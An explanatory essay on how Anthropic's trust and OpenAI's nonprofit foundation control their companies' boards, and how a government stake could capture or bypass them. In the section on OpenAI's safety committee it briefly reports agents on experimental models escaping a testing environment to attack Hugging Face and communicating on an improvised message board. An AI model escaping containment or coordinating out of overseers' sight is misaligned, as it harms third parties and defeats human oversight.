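# Independent trustees in AI company charters as a model for developers with state ownership

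## Trustee control of a company, and what changes when a state buys in

A trustee body is a group that holds power over a company's board for a stated purpose and has no financial interest of its own. Two American AI developers have one. Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), a report on the company's first day on the Nasdaq, 19 November 2026. The trust exists to hold Anthropic to its mission of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation fits the definition only loosely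 because it also had a financial stake, owning 26% of OpenAI Group when the present structure took effect in October 2025.

Both designs address the worry that private investors might push a company to put returns ahead of its mission. A national government with a large block of shares would be a different kind of stockholder. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested a 5% government stake in each leading developer (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). When TIME later asked Trump about government investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

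### How stockholders control a company

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their chain of control. Stockholders elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors manage the business or supervise the people who do, and they usually choose the chief executive. One opinion from the Delaware Courts collects precedents in which judges described directors as "the duly elected and authorized representatives of the stockholders".

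Stockholders cannot dismiss a chief executive directly. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a dispute in which stockholders tried to do so by written consent. The court found the consent ineffective because only the board could hire and fire officers. Stockholders or trustees who want a new chief executive therefore first need directors who agree. Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only elect and remove directors, who might dismiss him.

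The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to elect them, because directors have a reason to listen to anyone who can dismiss them. By default, holders of a majority of shares can remove any director with or without cause, which roughly means serious misconduct. Fellow directors have no such power. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, restated that rule and struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board.

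All this assumes that a company has only one kind of share. A share combines a vote with a claim on the company's money, but a company's charter (its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state) can separate the two by creating several classes of stock. Founders have often used share classes to sell most of a company while keeping most of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's five classes with such arrangements and with the one at the New York Times.

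Trustee bodies can use a provision of Delaware law that lets a charter give the holders of any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Suppose a government buys 60% of the ordinary shares in a company with seven directors, where a trustee body holds the only share of a class that elects four. The government receives 60% of the dividends and can elect and remove three directors, but it has no vote on the other four. Under the default rules, those four are enough to hold a meeting and carry a motion.

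That is a strong defence on paper, with some gaps. The class-only rule covers removal without cause, so other stockholders might be able to remove a trustee-elected director by alleging misconduct. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of seats does not guarantee control of the board, and it can give some of the board's powers to someone else. A state negotiating a stake could ask for terms like these. One example is the golden share, which carries a veto over specified decisions whatever the size of the stake. The US government already has one in U.S. Steel.

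### Writing a public purpose into the structure

The right to choose directors would be of limited use if the law obliged those directors to put stockholders' wealth first. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) explains that the task of directors in a traditional Delaware corporation is ultimately to promote stockholder value. In 2013, Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, its directors must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations.

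The duty is real but hard to enforce. Directors do not owe it to the public, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. They need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, while 2% of the company is worth some $22 billion. A pension fund or a government could easily meet the $2 million threshold, but a person harmed by an AI system would also need to own that much stock to bring such a suit.

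Even a plaintiff who qualifies to sue faces a legal test that favours directors. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) analyses the case in which the court first applied this test, on 29 July 2026. A private public benefit corporation needed capital. Two existing investors, one with two designees on the board, supplied it as convertible debt that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of independent directors that had negotiated the deal. In a traditional corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan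 Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot make this their sole aim, and dismissed the claims.

Informed and disinterested directors of a public benefit corporation could probably sell control to a government for less than the highest price and keep the law's protection. They could also refuse the highest bid because the buyer threatened the mission. Because directors have this freedom, a great deal depends on who they are and who can dismiss them.

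Anthropic reached much the same view before the court did. When it presented its trust, it wrote that the form made it lawful for directors to consider the public but did not make them accountable to the public, because only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

That stockholder is a purpose trust, an unusual legal vehicle that has a goal in place of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a purpose trust is valid so long as its purpose is not impossible to attain, and a person appointed by the trust's terms can enforce it. Business Law Today (2019) describes how Facebook used the same statute earlier to set up independent oversight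 of its own decisions. The legislature can also change the rules for an existing trust, and it amended this statute in 2025, according to Northern Trust.

Somebody still has to be able to take the trustees to court. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company itself can do so, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage for long enough. The three are outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's arrangement, so they are authoritative on its terms but hardly neutral on its merits. The stockholder clause may not have been written with governments in mind, but a state that kept a big stake for some years might well qualify, and could then ask a judge to hold the trustees to its own reading of what benefits humanity.

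OpenAI instead has a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so no investor can buy it, and it can control a business through special voting rights that far exceed its financial stake. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate charitable organisation that controls OpenAI Group and holds a significant stake in it. That stake gives it a reason to care about the company's value that Anthropic's trustees are supposed to lack. Public officials also oversee a charity from the start. OpenAI settled its present structure after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did not need to own shares to take part.

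### Why stockholders keep an override

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, have no financial stake in the outcome and have no beneficiaries to answer to. Independence requires these conditions, but they also leave the trustees accountable to almost nobody. The trustees might neglect the job, or cripple the company because they misjudged a danger. They might also come under the influence of a rival, a donor or a government, which would then benefit from the protections on their powers.

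The override is a vote by which a large enough supermajority of stockholders (well above one half) can change or end the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified it by saying that the trust was an experiment, and that experiments rarely come out right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues call the override a "failsafe" against the trustees, and say that the threshold was to rise over time as experience accumulated and the technology grew more powerful. Some such power survives in the listed company. According to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

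A high threshold for overriding the trustees works as a safeguard because many stockholders with different aims have to agree, and they are unlikely to do so unless the trustees have plainly failed. The safeguard is weaker when one stockholder is very large. If a government already has half the votes, it can reach a 75% threshold by winning over half of the remainder, some of whom may depend on it for contracts or licences. Abolishing the override, however, would make the choice of trustees more important and give a government more reason to try to control it, because the other stockholders could never remove the people it had put in.

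### What sets a state apart

An investor who dislikes what the trustees are doing can vote, sue, complain or sell. A government that owns stock can do all of that, and it also writes the law, regulates the industry, buys the product and decides whom to prosecute. In CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compared the government to a referee who now has "a personal stake in the teams". He was concerned about fairness to competitors. Trustees face a more direct problem, because a stockholder may also be the company's regulator and one of its largest customers.

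A state's aims are also harder to predict. Anthropic's founders designed the trust to counter a known pressure, which was corporate law's tendency to favour stockholders' financial interests. A government might want faster development to stay ahead of a rival country, military uses that the company refuses, or jobs in a particular region. It might also want more caution than the company does. It can present any of these aims as the public benefit, and trustees with a duty to the public will find that harder to dismiss than a demand for dividends.

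Capture means that one party gains control of a body that was supposed to be independent of it. A serious objection to calling government influence capture is that an elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than a few trustees whom a company first selected. When a legislature passes a law that binds every developer, that is not capture, and trustees have no business resisting it. But a law passes in the open, applies to competitors and can be challenged in court, and a private request to a trustee has none of these safeguards. The democratic claim is weaker still where no legislature has voted, and DeHaven says that the Trump administration acquired its company stakes without congressional approval. Anthropic's mission also refers to "humanity", which is not the same group of people as the American electorate.

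### Votes, appointments and outside pressure

Buying shares and voting them is the most visible way for a state to capture a trustee body. The state can elect the directors the trustees do not choose, join an override, or support a change in the charter. Anyone with the charter and a list of stockholders can work out how close it is to succeeding. State ownership need not lead to capture. The US government, for example, paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape.

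Capture through appointments replaces the trustees without changing their powers or the charter. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, so a new majority could take over quickly and by the proper procedure. A government could influence these elections without owning shares, by letting the company know which candidates would make a contract or permit easier to obtain.

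Outside pressure can change what the people running a company dare to do, even when the rules and the people stay the same. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign; days later he announced that Tan had agreed to his suggestion of a 10% government stake. CBS News also describes the White House as instrumental in the reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, when a government stake in that company was still only an idea. Both episodes concerned who should run a company, a decision that Delaware law normally gives to the board. Neither company had a trustee body that might have resisted, so we don't know how much difference one would have made. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO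 vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may mean it, but while the voting rules protect the trust's right to choose directors, they don't protect anyone from pressure by a president who wants something else.

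## How Anthropic's trust elects most of the board

Anthropic's trust gets its power from a single share, whose rights grew in stages. The company first included the idea in the documents for its Series A, an early round of venture funding, in 2021. At the time, it called the body the Long-Term Benefit Committee and did not plan to let it elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the interval to look for weaknesses in the legal design and consider candidates. When it closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors.

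Morley and colleagues describe a board of five, of whom the trust would elect one at first, then two and finally three. Each step depended on the passage of time or on the company's reaching a fundraising target, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years in any event. Raising money could therefore give the trust its majority sooner, whereas it usually gives investors more say over a board. Anthropic softened this by creating one seat for Series C and later investors to fill.

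Anthropic went slowly partly because the trust was an experiment. It also thought that young companies often work best with few people to consult, while mature ones affect the public enough to need more checks.

By 2026 the board had grown to seven seats. The trust has had the right to elect four of them since February, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author. On 17 September Anthropic exchanged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares for one. The trust's powers did not change, because they belong to the class as a whole.

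The stock market listing changed much more. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the preliminary prospectus for investors, on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Its shares have traded since 19 November. The division of votes in Zinner's summary of the final prospectus matches the October filing.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic sets out five classes of common stock for the listed company. They allow a stockholder to own a large part of the company's value without having a vote, or to choose most of its directors without owning any of that value. Below, "general vote" means the ordinary stockholder vote on resolutions and on the directors the trust does not choose.

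| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | The general vote, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | The general vote, with 49.9% of the total between them | Full |
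| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Full |

An owner can hold a very large stake in Class N stock and still have no say over directors. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%, though both would shrink slightly if the underwriters bought the extra shares available to them. Together the two companies own about 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote, and each has a bigger stake than the US government took in Intel. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds roughly another 5% in the same class. A government could accept shares on the same terms.

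However, a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. So a government that bought Amazon's holding would probably receive voting rights that Amazon did not have.

Class A shares carry little voting power while Class F exists. They have one vote each, but together they can never exceed 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. The company warned buyers in its filing that they generally could not affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote". Even if a government bought every Class A share, the founders could outvote it in any election.

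Class E shares carry no economic rights and no general vote. Their holders matter mainly when someone proposes to change the protections around the trust. On thezvi's reading, employees and founders can then combine their votes to overrule the trustees.

### The founders' single share

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority decides how the LLC casts the Class F vote, so any four of the seven can decide it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

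The seven also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares together, counting some stock options. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth roughly $141 billion, or 13% of a company then valued at about $1.1 trillion. Their control does not depend on keeping this wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F. Issuing new shares cannot dilute the Class F vote.

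Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders' majority of the general vote elects only a minority of the board. It also spreads the vote among several people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. A government that wanted the founders' votes would have to win over four of the seven founders. But they are close colleagues, some of whom met more than a decade ago, and a threat that swayed one might well sway the others.

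The LLC's seven members could also fail to form a majority, in which case the LLC generally has to split the Class F vote in the same proportions as the Class A holders split theirs. On a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if at least one of the seven abstains, but if one founder left, the remaining six could split three to three.

If a government had 60% of the Class A votes cast at such a moment, it would also gain 60% of the Class F vote. It would then have 60% of the general vote, enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A holding of that size is far beyond the 5% that Altman suggested, but the deadlock rule gives a big stockholder a way to win those seats before the founders have gone.

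### Counting the seven seats

According to Anthropic's October filing, the trust "generally" has the right to elect "a majority" of the authorised directors. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, writes that the general vote elects three directors and the trust elects four, but one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. Press accounts report that the trust would nominate the director for that seat, the board's seventh, and the board's nominating committee would have to consent.

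The arrangement was different before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reconstructs it from the charter then in force. Its author, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, inferred some of the details.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Directors on 7 October 2026 | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common stockholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | The general vote, where Class F has 50.1% |
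| 1 | Investors with voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi | The general vote, where Class F has 50.1% |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The trust, with further approval for one seat |

The listing in effect gave the founders control of another board seat, which Anthropic had created in 2023 so that investors would always have a director of their own. That seat is now filled by the general vote, which the founders can win without help. They may choose to keep an investor in it, but outside investors can no longer insist on that.

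The trustees can appoint three of the seven directors without anyone's consent, which is one short of a majority, so their majority depends on a fourth director whose appointment needs approval. If the first three voted to delay a product and the three directors whom the founders elected voted against it, the remaining director would decide. The trustees are unlikely to have put forward someone hostile to their purpose, but they also had to find someone the approving body would accept.

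If the nominating committee does have the power of consent, its membership matters. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power has thus helped a founder join the body that reportedly has to approve the trust's seventh director. The committee's consent may be a formality if directors elected by the trust outnumber her, but the founders' side has a veto if it holds a majority.

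An empty seat could be worse for the trustees than a compromise candidate. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, as loops explains. If that rule still applied after the listing, Dario Amodei would decide most three–three splits whenever the seventh seat was vacant. Anyone with the power to refuse candidates could then give him the casting vote by refusing all of them. Without the rule, a tied motion would fail, which would favour anyone who wanted no change, including a chief executive whom three directors wanted to dismiss.

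Anthropic has already had such a vacancy. The trust appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Jay Kreps resigned from another of the trust's seats in May, so all four seats seem to have been full for seven weeks at most. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. In the months after he resigned, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only half of the serving directors, and the chief executive could break ties.

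According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the investors' own director to approve certain matters, which were listed in a confidential agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five people, so four votes would not have been enough without the investors' director. Anthropic had removed this rule from the charter by October, but a government that negotiated a large investment could ask for something similar. The trust would keep its four seats, but its directors could not approve the decisions on the government's list by themselves.

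### What the trustees can do with their powers

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors, and most of their other powers help them use it well. They have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. The examples loops gives include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice does not let the trustees block an action, but it gives them time to speak to the directors they elected and, if necessary, replace them before the company acts.

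A government buying more than half of Anthropic would presumably trigger a notice of this kind, but one buying 5% on the stock market might not. If Anthropic itself issued the shares, the directors would at least know about the sale, because issuing stock is a board decision.

The trustees can also ask for information and resources they reasonably need. Morley and colleagues describe this right as broad, but the company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The customer exception could matter if a government were both a stockholder and a large buyer. The trustees might want to know whether a defence contract's terms conflicted with the company's mission, and the company could have grounds to withhold the contract. The directors would be better placed to find out, which is another reason for the trustees to choose them carefully.

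Finally, the trustees give non-binding advice. Anthropic says they counsel both the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks.

The trustees have little authority beyond these powers. Popular AI notes that the S-1 gives them no role in daily management or strategy. They cannot dismiss the chief executive or decide whether Anthropic releases a model. Class T also has no part in the general vote. If another company offered to merge with Anthropic, the trustees could try to stop the deal through the board, which has to approve a merger, but they could not vote on it with the stockholders.

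The trustees can influence a model release only indirectly. Suppose they think a new model is too dangerous to release. They can request the test results and tell the directors what worries them. If four directors agree, the board can order a delay. If the directors disagree, the trustees can start to replace them, but they have to find suitable people and may need someone else's approval for one of the replacements. The new directors then have to understand the problem and vote. The company could release the model long before that vote.

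Anthropic designed the trust for long-range questions rather than routine disputes of this sort. In 2023 it wrote that it expected the trustees to concentrate on these questions, such as whether the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and whether they would protect those models against attackers with the resources of a nation state. Trustees who choose directors over several years can influence both, and can make it more likely that the board has thought about a dangerous release before it has to decide on one.

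The trustees' freedom to choose directors may have limits that the charter does not contain. loops found references in the pre-listing charter to a voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. The agreement was not public in early October, and loops said it might bind the trust to elect directors in certain ways. A government that wanted influence over the board could try to get a promise of this kind from the trustees, and the list of share classes would not show it.

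### When most of the founders have left

Class F ends once the number of founders in Founder LLC, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. Until then, those who stay keep the whole 50.1% vote. If only three are left and the LLC continues to decide by majority, two people could decide how that vote is cast. A government could pressure two people much more easily than the four needed for a majority of seven, and it could do so without owning any stock.

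When Class F disappears, only Class A holders will have the general vote. A government with more than half of the Class A votes could then elect three directors, even if the remaining founders objected. The trust would keep its four seats, because Class T has no expiry date. thezvi concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from that point, but doubts that it looks like a body for AI safety rather than for good corporate governance in general.

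The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. The Standard says companies once favoured this structure as a defence against hostile takeovers. Seven directors would make two groups of two and one of three. If each group contained one of the directors whom Class A elects, a government with a majority of Class A votes would need three annual elections to replace them all.

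Staggered terms could also restrict the trustees. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, although a charter can provide otherwise. If Anthropic's charter lets the trust remove its directors without cause, staggered terms would barely restrict the trustees. If it does not, they might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who ignored them. This delay would be useful if a government had captured the trust, because the new trustees could not immediately replace the directors their predecessors had chosen.

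If the founders left, the trust would become a more attractive target. While Class F exists, a government that gained control of the trustees would still face three directors elected by the founders, and perhaps a committee with a say over a fourth. Once Class F no longer existed, the government could control the whole board by adding seats won through Class A to the trust's four.

Anthropic has considered what would happen if someone with no commitment to its mission acquired the Class T share. According to The Standard, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the new holder would choose most of those directors, and could look for people who sincerely believed that the holder's policies were best for humanity. A court would have little reason to intervene, because the legal test for directors of a public benefit corporation is lenient.

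## How OpenAI's foundation controls the company

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group through a special class of shares called Class N. Ordinary stockholders elect none of the directors, whereas at Anthropic they elect three of seven. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but it carries no general vote.) A government could buy 60% of OpenAI Group's ordinary stock and still be unable to put anyone on its board.

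OpenAI's original plan, proposed in December 2024, would have made the nonprofit a minority stockholder that ran charitable programmes and had no control over the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers, AI safety advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the plan. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and pressed for the nonprofit to stay in control.

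In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's revised recapitalisation plan, in return for written commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the commitments in Delaware's statement of no objection. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement containing nearly the same commitments.

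### The rights attached to Class N

As long as the foundation holds the Class N stock, it alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, although a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove some of them. Under California's memorandum, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or its main assets, issue more Class N stock, or amend its charter in a way that singles out the Class N holder for worse treatment. It also generally needs approval to create other shares that can vote for directors.

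A government that wanted board seats in return for its money would therefore have to persuade the foundation as well as the company. The memorandum makes an exception for some Class B stock issued in acquisitions and similar deals. The foundation would presumably keep its sole right to appoint directors even then, but a large buyer's lawyers would read that clause closely.

In one respect this protection is stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, because OpenAI Group's stockholders cannot vote Class N away by themselves, while Anthropic's stockholders can override the trust. The foundation can still give up Class N. The memorandum leaves that decision to the foundation's board and sets no price, waiting period or special test beyond the directors' existing duties to the mission.

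The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. The notice requirement does not name a surrender of the foundation's shares, but that would be hard to describe as anything other than a change of control. A state that wanted to run OpenAI would probably do better to try to influence the foundation's directors than to buy stock, because no purchase of ordinary shares could give it the control that the directors could hand over in a single vote.

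### A controller with money at stake

When the restructuring closed, the foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. This dilution did not weaken the foundation's power over the board, because that power comes from its Class N shares.

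The foundation also has a warrant, which is a right to receive shares later. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the payout grows with the price. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but has not disclosed the amount. In the restructuring, the nonprofit gave up its claim to any profits above 100 times an investor's original holding, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

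Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias decisions about releasing models by giving the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution. That is possible, but the payout depends on the share price at the end of 15 years, and a reckless release that ruined the company would make the warrant worthless.

The foundation's stake may matter more if a state becomes a stockholder. A government can raise the share price with a defence contract or a decision not to prosecute, which could add billions to the foundation's endowment. The foundation's directors would not receive that money, but they would have a charitable reason to accept terms that Anthropic's trustees could more easily refuse. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not clarified whether the shares for the proposed 5% government stake would come out of the foundation's holding.

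### The committee that can halt a release

The foundation controls the technology most directly through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Altman was a member and the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. He has no seat on OpenAI Group's board but can attend the board's meetings and receive its papers. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

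OpenAI's committee can give this order itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to work through the directors.

The committee seems to have used this power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. Outsiders don't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so they cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a release the company badly wanted.

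The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. They depend on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published. OpenAI also has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. A government with a majority of the ordinary shares could not cancel the contract by shareholder vote alone. The foundation and the company could presumably amend it, but they would have to send California any material amendment promptly and give notice before materially changing the committee's authority.

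A veto over releases does little to prevent harm from a model that has not yet been released. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could have insisted on safer testing if it had known about the problem. In May, employees had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 11 September.

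### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the foundation, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity. The company's directors can usually balance that mission against stockholders' returns, as in any public benefit corporation. But on safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

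The charter's limit on what directors may consider in safety and security decisions could matter a great deal with a state stockholder. If a government wanted a risky model released early to help its army or create jobs, the charter would bar the directors from weighing those aims unless the government persuaded them that the release was good for humanity. The limit does not apply to other decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

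The company also agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles, and use it to carry out the mission. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A government racing a rival country might dislike this promise more than any other. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company the way the mission-only rule does.

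The attorneys general also obtained ways to monitor the company and its foundation. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. When the foundation gives its 21 days' notice of a major change, California can hire experts at the foundation's expense. An incomplete notice does not count as filed.

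Notice of a deal does not let the attorney general veto it, however. If he objected, he would have about three weeks to go to court or persuade the foundation to drop the deal.

The public cannot enforce these promises directly. California's memorandum applies only to its two parties. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies in this case as "all of humanity". Musk's lawsuit made useful testimony public, but the memorandum gives no private plaintiff, including Musk, the right to enforce its terms.

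### Two boards with mostly the same members

The foundation's power to replace the company's directors depends on its willingness to use it, and most of the people who would decide are also company directors.

| Date | Foundation directors | Of whom also OpenAI Group directors | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Paul Christiano |

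OpenAI committed to reducing the overlap within a year. It said that a second foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board, which suggested that one of the seven shared directors would leave the company's board. None had done so by September 2026. In July, while considering a stock market listing, OpenAI added two bank chief executives to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the listing might come in 2027. On 9 September Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

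Christiano's appointment fulfils Delaware's version of the commitment, which calls for two foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's version refers to "at least one current" director, which, read strictly, might mean someone who was already on the foundation's board in 2025. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners one year after the deal, accepts that he meets the requirement but calls this the bare minimum. The proportion of foundation directors who also sit on the company's board fell from 88% to 82%, but their number rose from seven to nine.

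Critics say this leaves the company's leaders overseeing themselves. If the foundation voted on whether to dismiss the company's board, nine of the foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their own jobs. Altman is one of the nine, so he helps oversee the company he runs. Transformer reported that the foundation's directors largely defer to him. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever formal control the nonprofit had.

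Some directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten people on the foundation's board in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

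OpenAI says that sharing directors keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and helps "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who rarely saw the business would judge it poorly, and two hostile boards could give employees conflicting orders. But Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without being company directors. The foundation could stay informed in the same way if most of its other directors gave up their seats on the company's board.

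The overlap between the two boards may help the company resist an outside stockholder. In 2025 Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's powers would chiefly strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. They would be equally able to resist a government that tried to impose its own directors. The overlap is more dangerous if Altman and his colleagues want a deal with that government, because only two members of the foundation's board are not also directors of the company.

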